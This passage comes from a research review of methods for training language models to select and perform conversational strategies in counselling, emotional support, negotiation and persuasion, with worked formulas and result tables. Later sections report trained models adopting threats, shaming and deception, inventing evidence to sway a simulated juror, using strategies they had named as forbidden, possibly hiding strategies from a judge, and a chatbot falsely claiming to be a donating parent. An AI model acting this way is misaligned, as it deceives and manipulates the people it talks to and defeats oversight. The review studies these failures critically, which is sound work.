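Nobody coded conversations with the models before fine-tuning, so the study can't show how much fine-tuning improved their motivational interviewing (MI). The only before-and-after comparison is overlap with GPT-4's rewritten replies. BLEU-4, which counts matching phrases of up to four words, rose from about 2 to about 6 out of 100. This mostly shows that the models learned to write more like GPT-4. The models were prompted to use MI as a whole and were never given a strategy for a particular turn, so the scores describe general quality, not how well the models choose a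 strategy or carry one out.

### What a single example leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning normally gives the model one correct reply for each point in a conversation. If the human supporter asked a question at that point, training reduces the loss −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to asking a question.

The model calculates these probabilities from a score for each strategy. A training step raises the score for a question and lowers every other strategy's score in proportion to its current probability. If the model gives reflection a probability of 0.4 and advice 0.04, the step lowers reflection's score ten times as much as advice's, even if a reflection would have been almost as good as the question and advice would have been a mistake.

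From many conversations, the model can still learn that supporters rarely give advice early. But it learns how often people choose each strategy in similar situations, which is weak evidence of how bad the alternatives would have been. In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) therefore train models on both good and rejected replies.

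### Searching for better and worse strategies

Zhao and colleagues' method, Chain-of-Strategy Optimization (CSO), tries several strategies at the same point in a conversation and simulates what follows. They started with 100 conversations from ExTES, a collection of emotional support conversations generated by ChatGPT, and merged the collection's strategies into eight. GPT-4o-mini played the person seeking help, the supporter, a strategist who rated the possible strategies, and a judge who scored the replies.

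The search builds a tree in which each branch is a different strategy. It repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the first message, the search follows the most promising branch at each level.
2. When it reaches a new branch, the supporter writes a reply using that strategy and the person seeking help answers. The strategist then rates the strategies that could come next.
3. The search simulates a few more turns with the highest-rated strategies, and the judge scores them.
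4. The search uses the average score to update every branch on the path it took.

The most promising branch in step 1 is the one with the highest value of:

*Q* + *P* × √*N*ₚ / (*N* + 1)

*Q* is the branch's average reward so far, *P* is the strategist's rating converted to a probability, *N* is the number of visits to the branch, and *N*ₚ is the number of visits to the point where the branch starts. The second term favours branches the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has visited a point 16 times. A question with an average reward of 0.6, a *P* of 0.3 and seven visits has a value of 0.75. A reflection with an average reward of 0.4, a *P* of 0.2 and one visit has a value of 0.80, so the search tries the reflection next.

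The judge scores each reply from 0 to 4 on empathy (*E*), information (*I*), human-likeness (*H*) and strategy (*S*). The reward is:

*R* = (*E* + *I* + *H* + 7*S*) / 10 − 3

Branches with an average reward above 0.5 can supply preferred replies, and alternatives below 0.5 supply rejected ones. Strategy outweighs everything else combined, so a branch that averages 4 for strategy and 3 for everything else gets 0.7 and passes, while a branch with those averages swapped gets 0.3 and fails.

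The search turned the 100 conversations into 423, with 3,113 preferred supporter replies and 8,157 rejected ones. Some of the variety arose because the researchers instructed the strategist not to use the same strategy twice in a row.

### Training on the pairs

Zhao and colleagues then trained models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The method compares the model in training with a frozen *reference model*, a copy from before preference training began. Let *r*ᵥᵥ be the preferred reply's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference model, and let *r*ₗ be the same ratio for the rejected reply. The loss for one pair is:

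*L* = −ln σ(β ln *r*ᵥᵥ − β ln *r*ₗ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The constant β sets how strongly a change in the ratios affects the loss. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that after some training the preferred reply has become 1.5 times as likely and the rejected reply 0.6 times as likely. Then:

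- β ln 1.5 − β ln 0.6 = 0.0405 + 0.0511 = 0.0916
- σ(0.0916) = 0.523
- *L* = −ln 0.523 = 0.648

The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare. Ratios of 0.75 and 0.3 would also give a loss of 0.648, even though both replies would have become less likely. DPO therefore trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other, but doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the preferred reply more often.

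The table gives proficiency (how well the model's choices match the reference strategies, out of 100) and preference bias on ExTES. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| Model | Proficiency, untrained | Proficiency, fine-tuned | Proficiency, CSO | Bias, untrained | Bias, fine-tuned | Bias, CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
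| Llama 3.1-8B | 29.8 | 31.3 | 34.5 | 1.18 | 2.65 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 19.8 | 21.5 | 23.2 | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.09 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 31.3 | 31.4 | 35.8 | 1.33 | 1.55 | 1.23 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved proficiency only slightly and raised Llama's bias to the highest value possible with eight strategies. CSO produced higher proficiency and lower bias than supervised fine-tuning in all three models. When the researchers trained all the weights, CSO again improved proficiency, but Gemma's bias was higher than with supervised fine-tuning (1.54 compared with 1.29).

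To test whether the search mattered, they also trained models with rejected strategies picked at random. For Qwen, random selection worked almost as well as the search, with a proficiency of 22.9. The search beat random selection by 2.7 points for Llama and 5.9 points for Gemma.

The choice of preference algorithm also mattered. When all of Gemma's weights were trained, KTO, an alternative to DPO, reached a proficiency of 39.7. SimPO, another alternative, reached 26.7, which was below the 32.5 from supervised fine-tuning.

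CSO seems to improve the model's choice of strategy more than how well it carries that strategy out. People compared 100 of the training pairs and judged the preferred reply's strategy better in 61% of them and worse in 15%. When people rated how well replies matched their intended strategies, the preferred and rejected replies scored almost the same (3.60 and 3.47). The pairs therefore mostly show the model which strategy to choose.

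Crowdworkers found CSO's reply more acceptable than the fine-tuned model's in 68% of cases and less acceptable in 20%. Longer replies could explain some of this preference, because the preferred replies in the training data were 27% longer than the rejected ones.

### Separating the strategy from the wording

A CSO pair usually differs in both its strategy and its wording, and DPO treats each strategy and reply as a single text. The probability of that text is a product:

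P(strategy, reply | context) = P(strategy | context) × P(reply | context, strategy)

The ratios of 1.5 and 0.6 could therefore come entirely from changes in how likely the model is to choose each strategy, or entirely from changes in wording. In the second case, the model would be as likely as before to choose the wrong strategy. The loss is 0.648 in both cases, so it can fall without the model getting better at choosing strategies.

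Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *DecoupledESC* that a rejected reply may be partly good. Training against a reply with the wrong strategy but good wording also discourages the good wording. They argue that rejecting a reply with the right strategy but poor wording likewise discourages that strategy.

The second argument is less convincing. If both replies in a pair use the same strategy in the same context, the strategy's ratio is the same for both and cancels out of the loss, so the pair doesn't directly train the model's choice of strategy. It could still affect that choice indirectly, because the same weights produce the strategy and the wording.

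The researchers tested different kinds of rejected reply in a single model that both chose the strategy and wrote the reply. The preferred reply always used the right strategy and was well worded. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1-8B on ESConv. GPT-4.1-mini scored empathy out of 5.

| Rejected replies in training | Proficiency | Bias | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong strategy and poor wording | 21.8 | 0.22 | 2.38 |
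| The same, plus right strategy with poor wording | 19.7 | 0.29 | 2.45 |
| The same as the first row, plus wrong strategy with good wording | 21.1 | 0.22 | 2.22 |
| All three kinds | 19.9 | 0.28 | 2.41 |

Pairs that differed in both respects gave the best strategy selection, even though their signal is ambiguous in principle. Adding pairs with the same strategy made the replies more empathetic but worsened selection. The results for Qwen followed the same pattern. The problem seems to be that one model has to learn both to select a strategy and to write the reply from the same pairs, and data that helps with one can harm the other.

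Zhang and colleagues therefore train two models, a strategy planner and a response generator. The planner learns from 21,370 pairs of strategies, each containing the human supporter's choice and a mismatched choice from a fine-tuned model. The generator learns from 11,887 pairs of replies that share the same assigned strategy. In each pair, one reply is from the human supporter and the other is from a model and was flagged by an LLM as unempathetic, formulaic or too quick to change the emotional tone. Both models use the DPO loss, with probability ratios computed from P(strategy | context) for the planner and P(reply | context, strategy) for the generator.

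| Training on ESConv | Llama proficiency | Llama bias | Llama empathy | Qwen proficiency | Qwen bias | Qwen empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, fine-tuned | 20.0 | 0.26 | 2.22 | 20.3 | 0.31 | 2.29 |
| One model, then DPO | 19.9 | 0.28 | 2.41 | 19.0 | 0.30 | 2.36 |
| Two models, fine-tuned | 21.4 | 0.23 | 2.39 | 21.4 | 0.27 | 2.40 |
| Two models, then DPO | 22.9 | 0.15 | 2.64 | 21.8 | 0.22 | 2.54 |

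Separating the tasks helped even without preference training, and DPO then improved strategy selection only when the tasks were separate. Gains in quality were less consistent. GPT-4.1-mini rated the single DPO model more helpful than the two-model version for both Llama and Qwen, but three licensed psychology experts who compared the two Llama versions on 100 samples preferred the two-model version on every criterion, including helpfulness. Even so, by the researchers' own classification, only 27% of the best version's replies were free of psychological errors.

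The LLM flagged replies for their emotional quality, not for failing to carry out the assigned strategy. A reply that gave warm, specific reassurance when the assigned strategy was paraphrasing would not have counted as an error. The gains are therefore in choosing strategies and in general quality. Because each pair had an assigned strategy, the training could also have improved how well the generator carried out strategies if the LLM had flagged replies that failed to do so.

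The planner's pairs also treat the human supporter's choice as the right answer. In one example, a person who has lost motivation asks what the supporter does to stay motivated. The supporter disclosed something personal, so the data counts responding with a question as a mismatch. A chatbot that learns to make the same choice would have to invent personal experiences.

### Rewarding accuracy and confidence

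Zhou and colleagues train with reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. They suggest that a model's bias toward certain strategies comes partly from what it already knows, so they vary the rewards according to how well the model handles each conversation.

To measure this, they have the model reply ten times to the same conversation. *C* is the share of replies whose strategy matches the human supporter's. *J* is the evenness of the strategies across the ten replies, from 0 to 1. Apart from a small penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model, the reward is:

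- *C* + (1 − *J*) if at least one reply matches
- *J* if none do

Suppose the human asked a question. If seven of the model's ten replies ask a question and three reassure, *C* is 0.7, *J* is 0.29 and the reward is 1.41. If all ten reassure, the reward is 0. A mix of wrong strategies would earn more than 0, which encourages the model to explore when none of its replies are right.

Once the model is occasionally right, this formula gives a higher reward for repeating the same mistake than for making different ones. That repetition is close to the bias the formula should reduce. For example, if two of the ten replies match and the other eight all reassure, the reward is 0.96. If the other eight are spread evenly over four strategies, it is 0.43.

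The formula also gives every reply to a conversation the same reward, apart from the penalty. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), learns from differences in reward between replies to the same prompt, so the version used in training presumably scores individual replies as well.

The method reduced bias. The table compares its results on ESConv with those of supervised fine-tuning and ordinary GRPO, which rewards the right strategy and format.

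| Training | Qwen proficiency | Qwen bias | Llama proficiency | Llama bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 2.22 | 7.6 | 2.34 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.1 | 1.79 | 21.8 | 1.30 |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary GRPO | 26.3 | 1.73 | 22.7 | 1.27 |
| Fine-tuning, then the new reward | 26.2 | 1.12 | 24.3 | 1.03 |

Most of the improvement in proficiency came from supervised fine-tuning. The new reward lowered Qwen's bias but did not make it more proficient than ordinary GRPO did. On ExTES, by contrast, proficiency was 1.6 to 3.0 points higher with the new reward than with ordinary GRPO, and bias barely changed.

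Three annotators compared replies from the two reinforcement learning methods on 50 samples. They found the new method's reply more satisfying in 41% of comparisons and less satisfying in 25%. These ratings measure general quality, and the automatic measures assess strategy selection, so neither shows whether the replies followed their strategies.

The proficiency and bias figures can't be compared across studies, even when the model and dataset are the same. Before either team trained it, Llama 3.1-8B had a proficiency of 7.6 on ESConv in Zhou and colleagues' study and 14.1 in Zhang and colleagues' study. That gap is larger than any gain from adding preference or reinforcement learning to fine-tuning on ESConv in either study. The two teams used different test sets and apparently different prompts.

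### Giving credit to earlier turns

A good question may not help until several turns later, when the answer makes a useful suggestion possible. In *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to give early turns credit for these later benefits. They build a tree of simulated conversations, as CSO does, but train on whole stretches of conversation instead of separate pairs.

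Each point in the tree has a *flow*, which in the ideal solution equals the total reward of all the endings reachable from there. The model then chooses each strategy with a probability equal to its share of the flow. If asking a question leads to endings with a total reward of 3 and reassurance leads to endings with a total of 1, the model should ask the question 75% of the time and reassure 25% of the time. Training that only maximised reward could lead it to ask the question every time.

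In practice, the researchers estimate the flow by multiplying the average simulated reward by a value that the model learns. For any stretch of conversation from point *m* to point *n*, the loss is:

[ln *F*(*n*) − ln *F*(*m*) − Σ ln *p*ᵢ]²

*F* is the flow at each point, and *pᵢ* is the model's probability of choosing the strategy it used at turn *i*. If the flow falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over two turns, the probabilities of the two strategies should multiply to 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the product is 0.1 and the loss is (ln 0.25 − ln 0.1)², or about 0.84. A conversation with eight choices contains 36 stretches of one or more consecutive choices, so a single simulated conversation provides many training signals.

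On ESConv, the Affective Flow model had a macro F1 score of 63.6 for strategy selection, compared with 55.2 for GPT-4o and 60.5 for the best competing system. Without the flow rule, the Affective Flow model's score fell to 55.1.

The model's score of 63.6 isn't directly comparable with that of Zhang and colleagues' planner, though it is nearly three times as high. Zou and colleagues tested the model on conversations that their own search had expanded from held-out examples, so the reference strategies may partly reflect the strategies that the search tends to select. GPT-4o's high score also suggests that this test is easier, since GPT-4 matched the human supporter only 22.1% of the time in Kang and colleagues' experiment. The model also simulates several possible continuations before each reply, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

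GPT-5.2 and five annotators with a background in counselling also compared replies. The annotators preferred the Affective Flow model overall in 48.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 16.3%. These figures must involve a step beyond the published procedure, which takes a majority vote on each of 100 conversations and so would produce only whole percentages.

The training conversations may not reliably show how to carry out an assigned strategy. The prompt for the simulated supporter assigns a strategy but also recommends "emotional reflection or validation followed by one small supportive move" where appropriate. A supporter assigned to ask a clarifying question might therefore validate the person's feelings first, which may be good support but would break an instruction to only ask a question.

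### Do the gains extend to new strategies?

The table shows where each method's gain lies, who rated the replies and what data the researchers used.

| Study | Type of gain | Who rated the replies | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | General MI quality, with no coded baseline | Two graduate students trained in the MITI | Rewritten counselling conversations for training, role-played clients for testing |
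| Zhao and colleagues | Selection and general quality | Crowdworkers | ExTES |
| Zhang and colleagues | Selection and general quality | GPT-4.1-mini and three psychology experts | ESConv |
| Zhou and colleagues | Selection and general quality | Three annotators | ESConv and ExTES |
| Zou and colleagues | Selection and general quality | GPT-5.2 and five annotators with a counselling background | ESConv and ExTES, expanded by search |

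The four emotional support studies took their test conversations from the same collections as their training data and used the same strategies in both. Hu and colleagues tested situations that differed somewhat from the training data, which came from general counselling, whereas the role-played clients wanted to change particular habits. None of the five studies tested whether a trained model could follow a strategy that wasn't in its training data.

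A developer who wants to add a strategy later would need to know whether training on some strategies helps a model follow others. Researchers could train a model on seven of ESConv's strategies, describe the eighth in the prompt, and have people label the replies. If the model did no better on the eighth strategy than it had before training, it would have learned the seven strategies without learning to follow instructions about strategy in general.

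The clearest evidence that training helps models carry out a given strategy comes from Madani and colleagues, who greatly raised measured adherence by fine-tuning on replies matched to assigned strategies. Newer methods instead base the reward, or the choice of training pairs, on whether the strategy was suitable and the reply was good.

The scoring rubrics could discourage models from following a specified strategy. To get full marks for strategy in CSO, a reply must use "numerous" well-chosen strategies, although the supporter's prompt usually limits it to about 25 words. The Affective Flow rubric gives its highest mark to replies that combine several supportive moves when appropriate. Under either rubric, a reply that reflects, reassures and advises could score higher than one that follows an instruction to only reflect.

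A rubric for adherence would need separate items, such as whether the reply reflects the client's meaning and whether it avoids advice. None of the four methods that use preferences or rewards includes such items. The rubric could also require the judge to quote the relevant words, which made LLM judges agree more often in Chen and colleagues' study.

### Changing the model's internal activity

*Activation steering* aims at realisation more directly. A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, its activations. In the simplest version of the method, a researcher records the average activations for replies that perform a strategy and for replies that don't. With *h* for the activations at one layer of the model and *v* for the difference between the two averages, the researcher then changes the activations as the model writes:

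*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The constant α sets the strength of the push. The model's weights stay the same, so a developer could change the strategy at any turn by switching to a different *v*.

Evidence on conversational strategies is limited and mixed. Steering failed to produce some of the intended moves in Latent-IM and weakened in later turns in DIAL.

Steering could also reproduce the wording of a strategy without its function, because the difference between the averages would partly reflect phrases that often accompany the strategy, such as "it sounds" with restatement. Coders would have to label the steered replies for both advice and restatement to detect advice worded as a restatement.

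## What do planners learn from simulated users?

A developer can also train a small planner to choose strategies for the model that writes the replies, leaving that model unchanged. The planner needs feedback on its choices, but conversations with real people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually have it practise on a simulated user. This practice makes planners more successful in simulation, but they tend to end up using only a few strategies, sometimes including ones that a developer would not want to use on people.

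### How a planner earns its reward

Many recent planners build on PPDPP, which Deng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023). Each turn of a practice conversation has four steps:

1. The planner, a small language model, reads the conversation and picks a strategy from a fixed list.
2. A program turns the strategy into a written instruction, and ChatGPT writes a reply to fit it.
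3. A second copy of ChatGPT, playing the user, answers.
4. A third copy, the *critic*, judges how much progress the conversation has made.

In emotional support, the critic classifies the user as feeling worse, the same or better, or as having solved the problem. The system runs the critic ten times, converts the answers to numbers and averages them. *Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method and scores the four answers −1, −0.5, 0.1 and 1, so six answers of "solved" and four of "better" would average 0.64. The conversation succeeds if the average reaches a threshold and fails if it hasn't after eight turns. Each turn before the last carries a penalty of 0.1 to discourage long conversations.

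Reinforcement learning then makes a strategy more likely to be chosen if the rewards from its turn onwards add up to more than zero, and less likely if they add up to less. If a conversation succeeds on its fourth turn with a score of 0.64, the strategy in the first turn gets credit for about 0.34 (0.64 − 3 × 0.1). Training can therefore reinforce any strategy that the simulated user responds well to, even if the strategy was inappropriate or ChatGPT's reply didn't carry it out.

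On ESConv, ChatGPT without a planner succeeded in 76.9% of conversations. Adding a planner trained only to imitate human supporters' choices lowered this to 73.1%, while training the planner further with reinforcement learning raised it to 84.6%. A planner trained with reinforcement learning alone reached 83.8%, so the human examples contributed little to the final success rate.

### Prompting, search and varied users

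*Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes ProCoT, a prompt that has the model analyse its progress towards the goal, choose a strategy and then reply. ProCoT uses no rewards. In negotiation, the models still tended to compromise with the opponent.

*Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (Yu, Chen and Yu, 2023) presents GDP-Zero, which also needs no training. Before each reply, it simulates several possible continuations and picks the strategy that the search tried most often. To score a continuation, it asks the simulated user several times whether they would like to donate. One unlikely reply could mislead the rest of the search, so GDP-Zero stores only the sequence of strategies and can write new replies each time it revisits a branch. The search is slow, taking 36 seconds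 per reply with ten simulations and more than 12 minutes with fifty.

DPDP, a planner by He and colleagues, combines a trained planner with search. It uses the trained planner's most probable strategy if that is much more probable than the second, and searches otherwise. With search at every turn, DPDP succeeded in 99.2% of ESConv conversations, in an average of 2.13 turns. He and colleagues call this result unrealistic, since nobody is likely to resolve a patient's problem in two turns. The critic model had assessed the patient's state incorrectly and ended conversations too early. The same model supplies the rewards in training, so its mistakes also affect what the planner learns.

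DPDP's negotiation results also show how closely a planner fits its measure of success. Searching at every turn raised the share of negotiations ending in a deal from 74% to 97%. But the buyer's average result fell from 0.41 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the seller's target price and 1 is the buyer's. He et al. suggest this is because the search stops as soon as the buyer's benefit passes a set threshold.

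Zhang, Huang and colleagues argue in *Strength Lies in Differences!* (2024) that a single simulated user represents only one kind of person. Their planner, TRIP, trains with 40 simulated users who have different personalities, decision-making styles and ways of resisting persuasion. Before each turn, a language model also infers what the user wants and what they might say next. In simulated charity appeals, TRIP succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 44% for a version trained with one user and 32% for PPDPP.

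### Narrower choices

A planner's success rate doesn't show which strategies it used. *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared the strategies chosen by the planners PPDPP, TRIP, GDP-Zero and DPDP in price negotiation, emotional support and charity persuasion. It used the language models GPT-4.1, Llama 3-70B and Qwen-32B.

The table gives their results with GPT-4.1. "Bias" is Kang and colleagues' preference bias. Entropy measures how varied the strategy choices were and is calculated as −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of turns that used strategy *i*.

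| Method | Negotiation bias | Support bias | Persuasion bias | Negotiation entropy | Support entropy | Persuasion entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.22 | 1.38 | 1.02 | 1.59 | 1.32 | 2.08 |
| ProCoT | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0.89 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 3.84 |
| PPDPP | 1.64 | 1.61 | 2.92 | 1.30 | 1.28 | 0.26 |
| TRIP | 2.51 | 1.80 | 1.51 | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| GDP-Zero | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.57 | 0.61 | 1.91 |
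| DPDP | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.20 | 1.48 | 1.04 | 1.94 |

PPDPP's result for persuasion is extreme. The standard list for this task has ten strategies, so the maximum bias would be 3. PPDPP's entropy of 0.26 is equivalent to using one strategy in about 96% of turns and a second in the rest. The plain prompt's 2.08 is equivalent to using about four strategies equally. ProCoT's 3.84 is higher than ten strategies could produce even if used equally, so ProCoT may have named strategies outside the standard list.

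PPDPP and TRIP, which rely on reinforcement learning, had a higher bias than the plain prompt in all 18 comparisons across the three tasks and three models. The search-based planners, GDP-Zero and DPDP, had a higher bias in 11 of their 18 comparisons and a lower bias in the other seven, including all six in emotional support.

Lower preference bias didn't always come with more variety. In emotional support with GPT-4.1, GDP-Zero reduced the bias from 1.38 to 1.20, but entropy, which measures variety, also fell from 1.32 to 0.61. Both can fall together because entropy is calculated from every turn, while preference bias is calculated only from mismatches.

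### Tracing the bias to the simulated user

To find out where the bias came from, Huang and colleagues varied which language model wrote the replies, played the user and acted as critic. They tested all 27 combinations of three models in these roles with four planners on three tasks, for a total of 324 experiments.

They then measured how similar a planner's choices were in different experiments. With *P* and *Q* for two sets of strategy proportions and *H* for entropy:

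convergence = 1 − [*H*((*P* + *Q*)/2) − (*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*))/2]

Convergence is 1 if the planner used its strategies in identical proportions with different simulated users, and 0 if it used entirely different strategies. If a planner asks questions in 95% of turns and gives suggestions in 5% with one simulated user, and reverses those proportions with another, the convergence is 0.29.

Changing the model that played the user had by far the largest effect. In negotiation, convergence was 0.2 to 0.4 when that model changed, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 when only the writer or the critic changed. In emotional support, changing the user model lowered convergence to between 0.1 and 0.3. The critic's influence is less clear, because Huang and colleagues' figures show that it mattered most in persuasion, but their explanation implies that it should have mattered most in emotional support.

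These results show that the simulated user largely determines which strategies a planner favours, but not that it determines how strongly the planner favours them. For example, one simulated user might lead a planner to overuse reassurance, and another might lead it to overuse advice just as much.

Simulated users may also be too easy to please. *UP-NRPA* (2026), a newer search-based planner, gives its simulated help-seeker a list of possible responses, including that the problem is fully resolved. Its simulated donor is told to donate once convinced, with no real money at stake. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than people did, and more capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

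In Zhang and colleagues' wildfire experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote the operator's messages, played the residents and judged their decisions. The DiPS approach did worst with the first set of simulated residents but best with people, so a planner trained on that simulation could have learned to avoid DiPS.

### Do varied personas help?

TRIP's results suggest that practising with many kinds of user makes a planner more adaptable. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving their simulated users personalities and decision-making styles like those in TRIP. Bias rose in all 36 comparisons, with the largest increase, from 1.20 to 2.17, for GDP-Zero in emotional support with GPT-4.1.

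Huang and colleagues report that the overall difference was not statistically significant. This many increases with no decreases would be unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they are not, because they share models and tasks. There is at least no sign that the personas reduced the bias.

Huang and colleagues suggest that personas make simulated users more predictable. If a user with an "emotional" persona always gives in to emotional appeals, a planner can learn to make that appeal every time, even though real people respond less consistently.

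This is consistent with TRIP's higher success rate, because a planner can win over more users while relying on fewer strategies. TRIP also did better than PPDPP and a plain prompt in a test with real people, although only 20 crowdworkers took part. These results might satisfy a developer who wants persuasion by any permitted means, but would not satisfy one who has specified a mix of strategies, because the planner has departed from it.

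### Why human labels had the opposite effect

Kang and colleagues' planner greatly reduced ChatGPT's bias, probably because it learned to match a balanced set of human choices. Reinforcement learning instead rewards whatever works on the simulated user. If reassurance works slightly more often than a question, training favors reassuring every time.

PPDPP is trained first to imitate human choices and then with reinforcement learning. The imitation stage evidently didn't keep its strategies varied by the end. Measuring its bias before and after reinforcement learning would show how much of the narrowing happens during that stage.

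Bias usually fell when Zhao and colleagues trained models on simulated conversations, but their judge scored the choice of strategy directly and their instructions discouraged repetition. Huang and colleagues similarly propose a reward that penalises relying on too few strategies.

### Threats, shaming and deception

Most planners choose from a list that researchers have restricted to acceptable strategies. Huang and colleagues added unacceptable ones to see whether planners would adopt them. In negotiation, these included threats, aggressive demands and subjective criticism. In emotional support, the planner could minimise the problem, interrupt, confront the person or tell them what to do. In persuasion, it could ask repeatedly, coerce, shame or deceive.

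GPT-4.1 might have refused to carry out the unacceptable strategies, so the researchers described them in the prompt as part of an educational or experimental exercise. The model then followed the instructions 81% to 86% of the time. Over ten rounds of training, the two planners chose these strategies more and more often, and their success rates often rose.

In one negotiation, a simulated seller asks $550 for a sofa and loveseat, and the buyer offers $380. The buyer calls the fabric dated and warns that the seller may end up paying movers to clear the space. The seller keeps lowering the price and accepts after the buyer says "$420 right now or no deal".

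Huang and colleagues label that last demand a threat, though many people would call it ordinary bargaining. The example is better evidence that the simulated seller gave in too easily, which they attribute to GPT's training to be agreeable. A real seller could end the conversation and wait for another buyer, and the same tactic would then gain the planner nothing.

Planning against a simulated user doesn't always make a chatbot seem more manipulative. After talking to a chatbot about donating, people rated GDP-Zero 2.29 out of 5 for being manipulative, compared with 2.96 for ChatGPT without a planner. They also found GDP-Zero more convincing (4.38 versus 4.10). But GDP-Zero had no training that could have taught it what the simulated user would fall for, and Yu and colleagues hadn't given it any deliberately manipulative strategies.

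### Rewarding persuasion alone

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, published in October 2026 by Wei, Desai and colleagues, tests a single model that both chooses its strategies and writes the text. The model plays a prosecutor in criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, dating from 1674 to 1913. It receives a list of evidence and has three turns to convince a simulated juror that the defendant is guilty. The reward is the change in the juror's estimated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

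Wei and colleagues looked for 42 persuasion strategies and classed 11 of them as misaligned:

- Four distort the truth: false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours.
- Seven are coercive: dictating what the juror should believe, social punishment, impersonating an authority, creating dependency, misstating the rules of the decision, discouragement and threats.

The other 31 include appeals to guilt and fear, so a model could avoid all 11 and still break an instruction to argue from evidence rather than fear.

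The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 100 steps. When a juror began with a 10% belief in the defendant's guilt, the smaller model raised that belief by an average of 0.49 before training and 0.86 after, and the larger model raised it by 0.37 before and 0.86 after. The number of different misaligned strategies per trial also rose by more than a quarter, and the number of invented claims rose from about one to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained model cited surveillance video from a public house.

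Such inventions worked because the simulated juror couldn't see the list of evidence, and its prompt said that whatever evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true". There was also no defence lawyer to object. A real jury would probably not have believed the video existed.

The reward did not distinguish between honest and deceptive strategies. Logical appeals were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, as were false information and misrepresentation.

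### Is it enough to name the permitted strategies?

Wei and colleagues added all 42 definitions to the prompt and told the models to use only the 31 acceptable strategies and never the other 11. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per trial by only 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one. Fine-tuning on example arguments without misaligned strategies reduced the number by between 16% and 45%, depending on the model and who wrote the examples.

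These gains faded once the researchers rewarded the models only for changing the juror's belief. In some cases, the models correctly identified in their written reasoning which strategies were off limits, then used them anyway. Training the models to recognise invented evidence made them almost perfect at spotting it, but they still used about as many misaligned strategies as before.

Penalizing misaligned strategies worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one that an LLM judge found. For a juror who starts at 10%, the largest possible gain is 0.9, which three misaligned strategies would cancel. After 200 training steps with the penalty and the list of strategies, the models used 57% and 55% fewer misaligned strategies. Starting from models fine-tuned on GPT-5.4-mini's clean arguments increased the reductions to 72% and 61%.

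The penalty also reduced persuasiveness. With the penalty and no clean examples, the change in the juror's belief grew by only about a quarter during training, much less than without the penalty. Developers should welcome some of that loss, since part of the gain without the penalty came from invented evidence.

Coercion fell more than distortion did. One reason may be that the penalty depends only on whether a strategy appears, so inventing six claims incurs the same penalty as inventing one. Penalizing each invented claim might work better.

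These results depend on the judge model, which both applied the penalty and measured the improvement. The trained models could have learned to hide misaligned strategies from it. The judge's agreement with human reviewers (kappa 0.81) is somewhat reassuring, because the reviewers' small sample included arguments from models trained with the penalty. But the sample included none from models trained on persuasion alone, which invented evidence most often.

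A planner with a fixed list has the advantage that it can't select a strategy outside the list, but the list doesn't control what the model writes. When a simulated user says that they have their own children to support, TRIP selects "personal story", a permitted strategy whose instructions ask for an account of someone's donation or of a person it helped. The model replies, "As a parent myself", and says that it has given $100. Both claims are false, but Zhang, Huang and colleagues present the reply as an example of tailoring a strategy to the user.

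A developer who wants to rule out such replies therefore needs to check the text as well as the choice of strategy, and penalise violations if the system learns from rewards. The judge also needs something to check each claim against, such as the list of evidence in the Old Bailey experiment. A judge for a charity chatbot would need a similar list of facts about the charity, and a rule that the chatbot has no personal experiences to share.

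## Does following the strategy help the person addressed?

A reply can follow its strategy, contain nothing false and still not help the listener. Suppose a developer tells a counselling model to reflect, and a client with diabetes says, "I'm so tired of all this that I've stopped taking my insulin." The model replies, "You're worn out by having to manage it every day." A coder would label this a reflection, so the model followed the strategy. But a reflection alone was the wrong choice, because stopping insulin can be dangerous and the client needs medical help soon. Whether the reply helped is a separate question, because the client might still feel understood and start taking insulin again.

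A coder can tell from the transcript whether the reply followed the strategy, but deciding whether the strategy suited the moment takes clinical judgement. To find out whether people benefited, researchers have to follow them over time and compare them with similar people who received something else. Most experiments on language models assess only the text or raters' preferences, so much of the evidence on benefit comes from research on human therapists.

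### Adherence and outcome in human therapy

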